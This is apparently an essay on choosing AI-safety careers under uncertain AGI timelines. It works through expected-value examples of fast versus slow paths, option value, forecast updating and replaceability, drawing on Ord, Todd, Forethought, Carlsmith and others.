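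In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord allowed that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value. He still thought this a small loss for a project with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. He also warned against choosing a plan to avoid regret. Someone who spends four years on a project that AI suddenly makes pointless will feel like a fool, but may still have made the right decision with the information available.

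### The case for acting as if time is short

Many people who advise speed think the worked example is wrong about how a person's impact is spread over a career. In an ordinary policy career, a person gathers qualifications, wins promotions and does slightly better work each year for three decades, so a few years of study at the start reduce their total impact only a little. But if transformative AI is near, most of the good a person ever does may come in a few short periods when a disaster, a scandal or a new law makes officials willing to act.

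They compare the next one to four years with the start of the Covid pandemic. Some of the people who mattered most in March 2020 had spent years preparing for a pandemic. Others had no special training but were in the right place and reacted quickly. An epidemiology student due to graduate in 2024 was too late to influence the decisions made then. In AI policy, politicians already discuss proposals they would have dismissed a few months ago. They may make up their minds long before a student who starts a six-year doctorate today can advise them.

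This argument is strong if most of the important moments come soon, but not if they are merely rare and hard to predict. If a crisis is equally likely in every year before transformative AI arrives, someone who misses the first five years but is then twice as useful in a crisis has the same expected total as in the worked example.

Advocates of speed also have an argument that doesn't depend on timelines. Many questions in AI policy are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and some are narrow enough that a newcomer can read nearly everything about them in a few months. People who start early also learn on the job. If someone on the fast path produces one unit a year for five years and one and a half a year after that, the path's expected total rises from 12.4 to 16.4, slightly more than the slow path's 16.

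Skills learned on the slow path may also go out of date. If five years of preparation lead to 1.5 units a year instead of 2, the slow path's total falls to 12, which is less than even a fast worker who never improves would produce. The slow path has to produce at least 1.55 units a year to come out ahead. Anyone considering a long course should therefore ask how much better it would make them than working for the same years would. This is a much harder test than asking how much better they would be than they are today.

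The test is harder for some jobs than for others. A software engineer can learn most of what an evaluations team needs by working on one, but no one becomes a senior civil servant through eighteen months of independent study, and some research posts still go almost entirely to people with doctorates. The evidence that newcomers rise quickly consists mostly of stories about those who did, so it would be useful to know how many tried.

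Betting on early arrival is also safer, because someone who prepares for transformative AI in 2028 can do something else in 2029 if it hasn't arrived, while someone who prepares for 2038 gets no second chance if it arrives in 2028. The worked example already includes this advantage, since the fast path keeps producing a unit a year until transformative AI arrives, so it shouldn't be counted again.

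### How much more early work counts

A year's work might do more good if transformative AI comes soon. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, when more governments are likely to be involved. The work is also easier to target, because we know roughly which companies would build the technology, how they would build it and which politicians would be in office. And the world would be less prepared, so there would be more risk to reduce.

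The required size of this advantage depends on how likely early arrival is. The table below repeats the worked example, changing only the probability of the three-year case.

| Probability of arrival in 3 years | Early work must count this many times as much for the fast path to win |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19 |
| 30% | 5 |
| 50% | 2.1 |
| 60% | 1.4 |

Ord gives about a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive within three years. In the interview that 80,000 Hours published in May, Todd mentioned Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would automate AI research by the end of 2028. That is an earlier milestone than transformative AI, so the two forecasts aren't directly comparable. But someone who expects transformative AI as confidently as Clark expects automated research should take the fast path if early work counts at least 1.4 times as much as later work,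 while someone with Ord's view needs a factor of about 19. If both believe the factor is 3, the first should take the fast path and the second the slow path.

This table probably understates the effect of neglectedness. It makes work in 2027 worth more than work in 2040, even if transformative AI arrives in 2050, because many more people will be working on the problem by 2040. If each year's work is worth about 6 per cent less than the previous year's, the fast and slow paths in the worked example have equal value.

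Six per cent is low for a field that is growing quickly. McAleese estimated that technical AI safety staff had grown by 21 per cent a year. If the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there, it falls by about 17 per cent a year (1 − 1/1.21). To be the better choice, the slow path would then have to make someone about 3.7 times as productive, instead of 1.55 times. This is probably too pessimistic, because a bigger field also has more managers and organisations that can make use of newcomers, but the decline is still a serious problem for slow plans that promise only a moderate gain.

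Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines the opposite possibility. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Its note compares worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It defines leverage as the good a strategy can be expected to do if one of these scenarios happens, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

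Forethought separates two ways of doing good. One is to reduce the risk that AI takes over. The value of this is

reduction in risk × value of the future if AI does not take over.

The second factor is how valuable the future would be without an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a small group of people would then seize power. Forethought's two estimators each judged the chances of avoiding several such failures and multiplied those chances together. They estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be about 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2027. Very fast progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. By 2045 they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence, which lowered the value again.

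On these figures, a researcher who thinks the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are equally likely should concentrate on 2027 only if she could reduce takeover risk by at least 30 to 50 per cent more in that scenario than in the later one. Forethought finds it plausible that people who know the field well and can start immediately would meet this condition. It thinks donors should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because organisations can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two.

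The other way to do good is to improve how the future goes if AI does not take over, for example by making coups harder. Forethought tentatively concludes that this work has the most leverage if automation is ten or more years away, because the world is then more likely to avoid a takeover and so the work is more likely to matter.

The estimators warned that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 ahead, so their numbers are poor evidence for favoring any particular year. Their reasoning is more useful because it shows that the advantage of early work depends on the kind of work. Someone working to prevent coups should not simply reuse a multiplier estimated for misalignment work.

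Slow research may also be worth something if AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that people could hand an unfinished research agenda to AI systems able to continue it. Without such agendas, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement of what to study. If a five-year research project were worth one unit when AI interrupted it after three years, the fast path in the worked example would win only if early work counted 7.5 times as much, instead of 5. This applies to someone developing a new approach to alignment, but not to someone halfway through a law degree, because nobody else can use their unfinished coursework.

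### Todd's three timelines and the career stage

Todd's interview with Qureshi adds the person's age and experience to the calculation. He described three scenarios:

- The AI companies are right about their own progress. They automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI arrives around 2030 or even in 2028.
- The companies have underestimated the obstacles. Computing power grows more slowly, and automated AI research arrives in the early 2030s.
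- Present methods stop working well, adding computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

Having more time before AGI arrives makes it more worthwhile to build career capital and explore different options. Todd first gave the argument for acting as though the companies are right, because the world would then be least prepared. He then gave the opposite argument for a student who has just started college and might not graduate before AGI arrives. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate.

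Todd suggested weighing the two against each other. A person's ability to help rises over time while the leverage of work on AI falls, and he described the best year to aim for as the one where the two curves cross. But where they cross depends on the units used to draw them. The best year is instead the one when the product of ability and leverage is largest, which is when ability is growing by the same percentage as leverage is falling.

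A tenfold rise in ability over ten years is growth of about 26 per cent a year. If leverage falls by 10 per cent a year, the student should keep building her skills until her ability is growing by only about 10 per cent a year. An official near the top of her profession may already be improving by only 3 per cent a year, so she should use her influence now. This fits Todd's advice that younger people should mostly aim at the middle scenario and established people can concentrate on the earliest one.

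His factors of 10 and 100 compare a graduate with someone who reached an influential post. Most people who aim for such a post don't reach it. If a graduate has a one in five chance of becoming 10 times as useful and otherwise becomes twice as useful, her expected gain is a factor of 3.6. The chance that AI arrives before she reaches the post reduces that figure further.

Students can easily talk themselves into a slow path by assuming that it would achieve a great deal. Suppose a first-year student would achieve 4 units of impact by rushing into research if AI comes early and 3 if it comes later. Staying at university would achieve nothing if AI comes early and 40 units if it comes later. She should stay unless she is more than 90 per cent sure that AI will come early. If staying would achieve 6 units instead of 40, the threshold falls to 43 per cent. Her answer depends almost entirely on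 her made-up figure for what staying would achieve. She might get a better estimate by finding people who made the same choice five or ten years ago and seeing what most of them do now.

Todd's own history is a small piece of evidence for the fast path. Around 2015 or 2016, 80,000 Hours told its readers that it was a good time to start working on AI. Todd himself stayed in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, because it suited his skills and could change its priorities later. He said that many of the people who followed the advice now hold senior positions in non-profits, safety teams and governments, and that he almost wished he had followed it more himself. Those people became senior while working on the problem, so they got much of the benefit of the slow path without spending five unproductive years first.

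### One person's choice and the field's portfolio

A field of a thousand people can prepare for several possible AI arrival dates at once, but one person who tries may prepare badly for all of them. Half a doctorate plus half a lobbying campaign is often worth less than finishing either one. Ord told Wiblin that individuals need not hedge against every timeline as long as the field covers each plausible one. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise in government over a decade should not give it up just because AI might arrive first.

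Suppose the good that the field does for each arrival date grows with the logarithm of the number of people preparing for it, so each doubling adds the same amount. The field then does best if it divides its people in proportion to each date's probability multiplied by its importance. For the three dates in the worked example, suppose that work counts three times as much if AI arrives in 3 years as in 10, and a third as much if it arrives in 25. The best division is then about 64 per cent of people for the early date, 29 per cent for the middle one and 7 per cent for the late one. In a field of 1,100, nearly 80 people would prepare for the late date.

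Even people who think early work counts nine times as much as late work should want dozens of colleagues to prepare for AI that arrives in 25 years. A newcomer should look at how the field is already divided. If 80 per cent were already preparing for the early date, she would do more good by preparing for a later one, even if she thought the early date mattered most.

It is unclear how the field is divided now. Ord thinks that governments pay too little attention to early arrival, while people who work on AI risk already hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything that people are working on. Their publications are a poor guide, since urgent appeals attract more attention than years of work in a ministry. Labelling work by timeline can also mislead, because much of the work on short timelines would still be useful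 if AI arrived late, and someone who trains new researchers may be helping with all three dates.

Career advisers affect how the field divides between fast and slow paths more than any individual they advise. If an organisation tells thousands of readers to find a job by Christmas and they all do, the field makes a single bet on short timelines, however carefully each reader has thought about it. An adviser can avoid this by asking what each person would give up by starting now. A programmer between jobs would lose little, but an official one promotion away from running a department might lose the best opportunity of her career.

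Ruth is closer to the programmer. After fifteen years as an engineer, she would be useful to some teams immediately, and she probably has less to gain from three years of study than a 20-year-old would. She could take a job now in case AI arrives early, and still keep some of her savings for organisations that may be able to make better use of the money in the 2030s.

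## Keeping options open and deciding when to revise a plan

Whichever path a person picks, their forecast of AI will probably change before they finish it. They can't yet know which way the evidence will turn out, but they can estimate how likely they are to change their plan and how valuable it is to be able to change it.

### What today's forecast implies about later ones

Take a student who sees a 30 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, by the end of 2031. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the coming year's news will raise her forecast to 50 per cent. If it doesn't, her forecast has to fall to about 17 per cent, because

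0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 16.7% = 30%.

This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities a person expects to hold later, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it. Eliezer Yudkowsky derives it in a few lines in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If A is arrival by the end of 2031 and N is alarming news this year, then A happens either with N or without it, so

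P(A) = P(A | N) × P(N) + P(A | not N) × P(not N).

If the student expected her forecast to average more than 30 per cent a year from now, she would already have a reason to raise it. Suppose she plans to do a doctorate but would drop it if her forecast rose above 40 per cent. She then has a 40 per cent chance of dropping it within the year, even though on average she expects her forecast to stay at 30 per cent.

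The rule allows people to predict which way an estimate will probably change, though they often think it doesn't. Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives the example of a man in a boat who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10 per cent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill him. His risk of death is therefore 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will tell him so. He will probably see no sign, and his estimate will then rise to 10 per cent. Expecting this small rise is consistent with the rule because there is also a 20 per cent chance that his estimate will drop to zero.

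Forecasts with a deadline also change predictably as time passes. If the student thinks the risk of arrival is the same every year, and a year passes without arrival or any other news, her 30 per cent forecast for the end of 2031 should fall to about 25 per cent. Her estimate for the next five years would still be 30 per cent. She should therefore track a fixed date, or she may mistake the passage of time for good news.

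The rule also limits how strongly a person can expect to become more alarmed later. As Carlsmith notes, nobody should assign more than a 1/x chance to their probability rising x-fold. If the student starts at 30 per cent, she should give herself at most a 75 per cent chance of ever reaching 40 per cent. If she is almost certain that the next generation of models will raise her estimate above 40 per cent, her current estimate is too low.

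Carlsmith found a similar mistake in his own forecast. He had published a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 per cent chance that people would build the kind of AI that could cause one. Together these implied that he would be about 92 per cent sure things would be fine if he saw such a system, but he realised he would be much more frightened than that. The student can run the same check by imagining the news she most expects to read next year. If she already knows she would leave the doctorate because of it, she has a good reason not to start.

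### What flexibility is worth

Option value is the worth of being able to change course after learning more. It is the difference in value between the best plan that allows for a change and the best plan that doesn't.

Suppose the doctorate would do 10 units of good if AI arrives after 2031 and none if it arrives earlier, while a job now would do 6 units either way. The student's threshold is 40 per cent because the two options are equally good when the chance of AI arriving by the end of 2031 is 40 per cent. At 30 per cent, the doctorate would do an expected 7 units of good, so she prefers it.

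| Forecast after the news | Probability | Doctorate | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| 17% | 0.6 | 8.3 | 6 |

If she can switch freely after seeing the news, she takes the job in the first case and stays in the second, for an average of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8.3 = 7.4 units. The option is worth 0.4 units, or about 6 per cent of the plan's value. It is worth so little, despite a 40 per cent chance that the plan will be overturned, because the job is only one unit better even after bad news.

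Leaving also has drawbacks, such as abandoned coursework and months of applications. If these amount to a loss of one unit, the option to leave is worth nothing. The loss also splits the threshold for switching in two. Someone already doing the doctorate should leave only if her forecast rises above 50 per cent, and someone in the job should leave to study only if it falls below 30. Between 30 and 50 per cent, both should stay where they are, so two people with the same forecast can be right to make different choices.

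Keeping an option open is useful only if you might take it. A law degree might qualify someone for twenty jobs, but if she would only ever take one of them, the other nineteen add nothing. One reader of Ord's essay on broad timelines took a rule from a paper by Alexander Turner: when you don't know what you will want, go where the most choices remain open. That rule doesn't quite fit people who want to reduce AI risk, because they know roughly what they want.

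### When information is worth its cost

The value of information is how much it improves a person's choice, on average, if she gets it before choosing. It is zero if every likely result would lead to the same choice.

The page for Qureshi's interview with Todd recommends a guide by Matt Beard, an 80,000 Hours adviser, on getting into AI safety in three months. A trial of the work could also take about three months. Suppose Ruth could start now as either an engineer or a junior researcher, and couldn't easily switch later. Engineering would do 100 units of good a year. Research would do 200 a year if she has a talent for it and 40 if she doesn't, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she does. The expected value of research is therefore 88 units a year, so without a trial she should choose engineering.

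Now suppose she first spends three months on a research project. She has an 80 per cent chance of doing well if she is talented and a 20 per cent chance if she isn't, which gives her a 38 per cent chance overall. If she does well, she goes into research, where her output would average 141 units a year. Otherwise she goes into engineering at 100. Her output after the trial would therefore average about 116 units a year, but she would produce nothing during the three months. The trial is worthwhile if she expects to have at least 22 months before transformative AI arrives, and clearly so if she expects to have ten years.

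If she gave herself only a 5 per cent chance of being talented, a good result would raise it to 17 per cent. Research would then average 68 units, still well below engineering, so the trial couldn't change her choice and she should skip it. With these figures, a trial can change her choice only if her starting estimate is between about 13 and 71 per cent.

Applying for jobs is often cheaper than a trial. Ruth is considering resigning to look for a job full time. She thinks there is a 50% chance that employers want someone like her. If they do, she values the result as much as a 60,000-dollar donation, after allowing for lost pay. If they don't, she loses 100,000 dollars in salary over six months. Resigning straight away has an expected value of minus 20,000 dollars, so she should stay in her job.

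She could send five applications before deciding whether to resign. Suppose each has a 28 per cent chance of getting her an interview if employers want people like her, and a 4 per cent chance if they don't. If she resigns only after getting at least one interview, her expected gain is about 15,000 dollars. The applications might take her 50 hours, worth 5,000 dollars at her current pay, and one of them might lead to an offer that makes an unpaid search unnecessary. For someone who could never afford to resign without an offer, getting interviews wouldn't change that decision, although the applications could still lead to a job.

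The first rejection will probably affect Ruth too much. It should raise her probability that employers don't want her from 50 per cent to only 57, and five rejections should raise it to 81. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths about a question with two equally likely answers. People reacted too much to evidence that should have moved them to less than 60 per cent, and too little to evidence that should have moved them to 67 per cent or more. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong. When they could buy evidence, they bought too many weak pieces and too few strong ones. The experiment used small-stakes laboratory puzzles, but a person who loses hope after one rejection and then ignores the next four would be making both mistakes.

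### The case against flexibility

Many useful careers produce results only at the end. In the earlier worked example, five years of preparation doubled annual output, and the fast and slow paths each produced 10 units over ten years. Someone who prepares for two years, loses faith in the plan, works for two years and then restarts the preparation produces only 4, though she may have had a sensible reason for each change. A supervisor or a ministry may also put less effort into training someone who looks likely to leave.

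Frequent news makes this worse. Augenblick and colleagues also studied prices from more than 20,000 sporting events and from options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. In the options market, daily news resolved very little uncertainty until a few weeks before a contract expired, yet prices kept moving back and forth. Traders overreacted when the outcome was far away and tended to underreact when it was close. Prices also reflect investors' attitudes to risk, so they measure beliefs imperfectly. Still, traders seem to have made these errors even though they had money at stake, and someone who reads AI news every evening may well do no better.

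Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is risky. Ord thinks it very unlikely to clear until events are already happening, when only the bluntest responses will be left, so a person who keeps every option open until then has in effect chosen a blunt response. He also suggests that people who take long timelines seriously spend less time following who is ahead in AI each week.

I find no good answer to this for someone who changes course whenever a forecast moves.

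A plan can be firm about the next step and conditional about the later ones. A student can commit to the first two years of a doctorate without reconsidering during them, then decide whether to continue or leave with a master's degree. Each step should be long enough to give the person something they can use elsewhere. That might take six months for an engineer learning to build evaluations and three years for an official.

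Work aimed at short timelines often stays useful if AI comes late. Another of Ord's readers, who saw an even chance of fully automated AI research within five years, argued that work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes early. If so, starting with a job and studying later wastes less than studying first. Some careers, though, have no useful stopping point for the first five or ten years, so it makes sense to enter one only if it has a large advantage over the alternatives.

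### When everyone follows the same forecasters

Most people take their forecasts at least partly from someone else, which is reasonable because someone who has spent a weekend reading about the question will rarely forecast better than someone who has worked on it for years. Unfortunately, they tend to rely on the same people.

*Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of two online forums named the people whose timelines they relied on most. They named themselves and Ajeya Cotra each at least twice as often as anyone else, followed by Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky held closely related views, so consulting all three told a person less than it seemed to. The sample was small and self-selected, and some people may have claimed an independent view because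 it sounds better. But anyone who copied Cotra's cautious software forecasts in January 2026 made the same error she did.

Averaging many forecasts helps much less when their errors are related. If each forecaster is typically wrong by s years and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts is typically wrong by

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n) years.

If ten forecasters are each typically wrong by five years and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 1.6 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically wrong by 4 years, and using a thousand such forecasters would only reduce this to 3.9.

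Career advisers draw on the same sources that readers might use to check their advice. When 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI, Bowerman cited the Metaculus forecast, Epoch's research, the views of AI company insiders and a review of the arguments by someone who was about to join the staff. A reader who finds that the Metaculus forecast matches 80,000 Hours' view therefore hasn't found independent support for it. 80,000 Hours described its change as "taking a bet" and suggested that readers consider similar changes of their own. If several hundred readers make such changes in the same month, they leave the same courses and compete for the same jobs.

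*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends naming the person whose estimate you are relying on and asking other people how they reached theirs. The reader who gave an even chance of automated research within five years usually tells others something close to his own independent view, so that they don't copy a number he has partly copied himself. His full view, which takes other experts into account, is a little wider and has a later median. It makes sense to plan with the full view and report the independent one, as long as listeners know which they are getting.

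### Review dates and triggers

A flexible plan needs a date for the next review and a few triggers, which are results that would change the next step. Each trigger should include something observable, a deadline and an action, unlike "Reconsider if AI speeds up", which has none of these.

Triggers for revising a plan need to work in both directions. If a certain METR result by June would raise the student's forecast, then reaching July without that result has to lower it. She should write down beforehand what each result would mean. Otherwise she can justify the doctorate whatever happens, by reading fast progress as proof that the world needs deeply trained researchers and slow progress as proof that she has time to become one.

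Published scenarios are useful for deciding when to revise a plan because people can check them against events. In August, Lifland and colleagues did this for *AI 2027* and judged that the world was moving about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after its start would take 27 to 34 months.

One or two reviews a year are probably enough for most people. An earlier review makes sense when an offer is about to expire or after a result that the planner had considered very unlikely, such as METR's November findings on Anthropic. A new model that performs about as well as expected is not a reason to review the plan early.

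Ruth's plan could fit on one page. She sends five applications by the end of January 2027 and spends her evenings from February to April on a research project with a mentor. She keeps her job throughout and reviews the plan on 1 June.

| Result by 1 June | Next step |
|---|---|
| An offer from an AI safety organisation | Take it if the work looks useful, and stay at least a year before reconsidering |
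| Interviews but no offer | Ask what was missing, spend up to three months on it, and apply again |
| Five rejections without an interview | Keep the job, donate the 40,000 dollars, and review in a year |
| The mentor would hire her as a researcher | Apply for research posts, and consider training only if they require it |

None of these triggers is a forecast about AI. Ruth already leans towards starting work now, and a shorter timeline would strengthen that preference. A longer one would make three years of training look better, but probably not by enough to change her mind. Even if she were certain of having 25 years and still had a 60 per cent chance of a research job after training, a year of research would have to be about 23 per cent more valuable than a year of engineering to justify the training. She has no evidence of that before she tries the project.

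The forecast matters more for her savings. If her estimate of the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 rose from just under 30 per cent to above 50, she should probably bring forward the donations she had planned for the 2030s. She can make that decision on 1 June too. Until then, five replies from employers will be more useful to her than the AI news.

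## Counterfactual impact and replaceability

If one of Ruth's applications brings an offer, her counterfactual impact in taking the job will be

V(she accepts) − V(she refuses),

where V is all the good that happens in each case, whoever does it. Both cases include the choices of other people, such as the employer and the other candidates. They also include whatever Ruth herself would do with her time if she refused.

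Direct output, the good a person visibly does in a job, can be very different from counterfactual impact. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and revives the victim, but damages the victim's spine. The paramedics would have revived the victim without this damage, so the bystander's counterfactual impact is the spinal injury, even though his direct output is a saved life.

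Credit is someone's share of the praise for a result. A researcher may get all the credit for a discovery that a colleague would have made a month later. Shares of credit add up to 100 per cent, while the counterfactual impacts of several contributors can add up to more than the whole result.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative a person gives up. If Ruth's present job and donations do 3 units of good a year, a new job has to add more than 3 to be worth taking. V(she refuses) already includes those 3 units, so she can easily subtract them twice by mistake. When she compares two offers, she can avoid this by estimating all the good that would happen if she took each one and choosing the larger total.

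### The replaceability argument

Replaceability is the degree to which a job's results would have come about without the person who holds it. It was one of the main ideas that 80,000 Hours taught in its early years. The usual example is a surgeon, and the full argument runs as follows:

1. A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations.
2. If she had turned down the job, the hospital would have hired someone else.
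3. That person would have performed most of the same operations about as well.
4. Nothing else of importance depends on which of them gets the job.
5. A person's impact is the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise.
6. The surgeon's impact is therefore far smaller than 100 lives.

The definition of impact is hard to dispute, but the conclusion also depends on the factual claims about the hospital and the other candidate all being true. If the hospital would probably have found someone else, but nobody knows how good that person would have been, we can conclude only that the surgeon's impact is somewhat less than 100 lives.

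MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, used the replaceability argument to defend earning to give, taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. In his example, a graduate named Sophie could save ten lives a week as a charity worker, but if her replacement would save nine, she adds only one. Almost nobody else in the well-paid job would donate as much as she would, so nearly all the good from her donations is additional.

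Replaceability removes 90 per cent of Sophie's impact in this example, but it matters less in MacAskill's overall estimate. He guessed that a typical graduate could donate enough to pay for two charity workers, at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. He also guessed that half the good she would have done as a charity worker would have happened anyway. On these guesses, donating does 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as much good, and only one of the factors of two comes from replaceability. In a footnote he conceded that the effects of replacement can be much more complicated than his example.

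### Todd's retreat

In 2015, Benjamin Todd backed away from much of the emphasis that 80,000 Hours had put on the replaceability argument. He wrote in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* that he still thought the argument was good, but doubted that it was much use for comparing real careers.

He gave three reasons. First, the employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, so the post stays empty. Second, the top candidate may be much better than the runner-up. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) explains that the size of this gap depends on how ability is spread among the applicants. Third, the person who would have taken the job can do something useful elsewhere.

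Todd thought people used the replaceability argument to dismiss the good they would do at an effective non-profit and to excuse harmful jobs. Even if half of what a person does would have happened anyway, half of a large benefit is still large. He apologised that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that direct impact is typically close to zero, and had been slow to correct this. He worried that the suggestion had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours.

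Todd had noticed part of the problem years earlier. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), he criticised comparing a worker with one hypothetical replacement, because the replacement usually leaves or turns down another job, which somebody else then takes, and so on.

### Following the displacement chain

Suppose one AI safety organisation has a research post to fill and another has a policy post. The research post yields 10 units of good a year with Ann in it and 8 with Ben. The policy post yields 6 with Ben and 5 with Cal. If Ann accepts the research post, Ben takes the policy post and Cal leaves the field. If she refuses, Ben takes the research post and Cal takes the policy post. For simplicity, assume that Ann would do no good if she refused and that Cal does none outside the field.

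There are at least four ways to calculate Ann's impact.

| Method | What Ann subtracts from her 10 units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output | Nothing | 10 |
| Single comparison | What Ben would do in her post | 2 |
| Replacement level | What the weakest person able to get a job in the field would do in her post | About 3.3 |
| Full comparison | All the good that others would do only if she refused, less what they would do only if she accepted | 3 |

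The two posts yield 10 + 6 = 16 units with Ann in the research post and 8 + 5 = 13 without her.

Ann can also reach this figure by following the displacement chain, the series of job moves she sets off by taking a post another person would have filled. She does 2 more units of good than Ben would in the research post, and Ben does 1 more than Cal would in the policy post. Her impact is the sum of these gains, plus any good the last person in the chain does elsewhere. If Cal did 2 units of good elsewhere, Ann's impact would rise from 3 to 5.

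The replacement-level method is a shortcut for people who can't trace the chain. It is similar to how baseball statisticians compare a player with a substitute any team could easily find. Cal is the weakest person able to get a job here, so Ann needs to guess how good a researcher he would be. Ben does three-quarters as much good in policy as he would in research. If the same is true of Cal, he would do about 6.7 units of good in the research post, and Ann's impact is about 3.3.

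This is slightly too high because ability makes less difference in the policy post. Let a person's output be t × m, where t is their talent and m is how much the post rewards talent. The gains along the chain are then

m₁(t_Ann − t_Ben) + m₂(t_Ben − t_Cal).

If talent matters equally in the two posts, the shortcut is exact, because Ben's talent cancels out and only the difference between Ann and Cal remains. If talent matters less in posts further down the chain, the shortcut overstates Ann's impact. To use it, Ann must also decide who counts as in the field, which is hard when some candidates could work in ordinary technology companies.

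Comparing a researcher only with the next-best candidate can give the wrong answer about which job to take. Suppose she could join a large speciality in which five organisations have one post each. She would do 10 units of good at any of them, and the next five candidates would do 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. If she stays out, the candidate who would do 5 units gets a job. The total falls from 40 to 35, so her impact is 5 units, but comparing her only with the next-best candidate gives 10 minus 9, or 1 unit.

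She could also join a small speciality with a single post, where she would do 10 units of good and her only rival would do 8. Her impact there is 2 by either method. If she relied on the single comparison, she would therefore choose the small speciality, even though she would do two and a half times as much good in the large one.

All these figures depend on what other people do when someone refuses a post. In Ann's case there are three obvious possibilities.

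| If Ann refuses the research post | Total with Ann | Total without Ann | Her impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben takes it and Cal takes the policy post | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Ben takes it and the policy post stays empty | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Nobody can do it, and Ben takes the policy post | 16 | 6 | 10 |

An empty post further down the chain matters almost as much here as one at the top. Ann may therefore have a large impact even if her employer has an excellent second choice, as long as her taking the job frees that person to fill a post elsewhere that would otherwise stay empty.

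Delays in filling a post also raise Ann's impact. Suppose that, without Ann, the research post would stay empty for six months before Ben moved across from the policy post. Over two years she would add 9.5 units (5 in those six months and 4.5 in the remaining eighteen), compared with 6 if he moved at once.

Chains can also reduce a person's impact. If Ben would do only 3 units of good in the policy post but gets it over Cal because his CV is better, the total is 13 whether or not Ann takes the research post, so she adds nothing, even though she does her own job better than anyone else could. The gains along a chain are reliable only if employers usually pick the better candidate.

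### How many jobs one more worker adds

Economists can estimate the average effect of one more person entering a large labour market, even though nobody can trace every move that follows. MacAskill and Todd asked O'Keeffe-O'Donovan how many extra jobs of a given kind are created when one more person becomes willing to do them. In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), O'Keeffe-O'Donovan answered that the number is between zero and one in an ordinary competitive market.

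An extra willing worker pushes wages down very slightly. Employers then create a few more jobs, and some existing workers leave for other occupations. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which employers increase the number of jobs when the wage falls by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage of workers who leave when that happens. (Economists usually give the elasticity of demand a minus sign, but only its size matters here.)

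Suppose there are N jobs and the wage falls by x per cent. Employers create N × e_d × x/100 jobs, and N × e_s × x/100 workers leave. The newcomer needs one place, so these two numbers have to add up to one. The number of new jobs is therefore

e_d / (e_d + e_s).

If one more person enters a field with 1,000 jobs paying $100,000, and the elasticities of labor supply and demand are both 1, the wage falls by $50. On average, employers create half an extra job, and half of one other worker leaves the field.

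Employers can only create whole jobs, so most won't react if a newcomer lowers wages by 50 dollars, but that small drop may be enough for one employer to create a job. If a thousand newcomers together change the number of jobs, each of them has on average a thousandth of the effect.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan applied this reasoning to several kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Why | New jobs per extra worker |
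|---|---|---|
| Training places for British barristers | The number of places is roughly fixed, as if e_d were 0 | About 0 |
| Banking and consultancy | Workers can easily go elsewhere, so e_s is larger than e_d | Less than 0.5 |
| Any market with equal elasticities | Hiring and leaving respond equally | 0.5 |
| Charities | Staff strongly want to work there, so e_s is smaller than e_d | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 |
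| Very specialised employers | They can't find enough suitable people, so the market model doesn't apply | Close to 1 |

These are educated guesses, because economists rarely have good estimates for a single occupation. One study of American nurses estimated the elasticity of supply to an individual hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later study estimated it at 0.1. If the elasticity of demand is 1, the earlier estimates imply 0.2 to 0.4 of a new job, and the later one implies 0.9.

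Some employers seem to hire everyone who is good enough. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example and concludes that a person who joins such a firm takes nobody else's place. Paul Christiano objected in a comment that the firm has to set its standard somewhere and will probably raise it as its industry gets more crowded, so in the long run a newcomer still pushes someone out.

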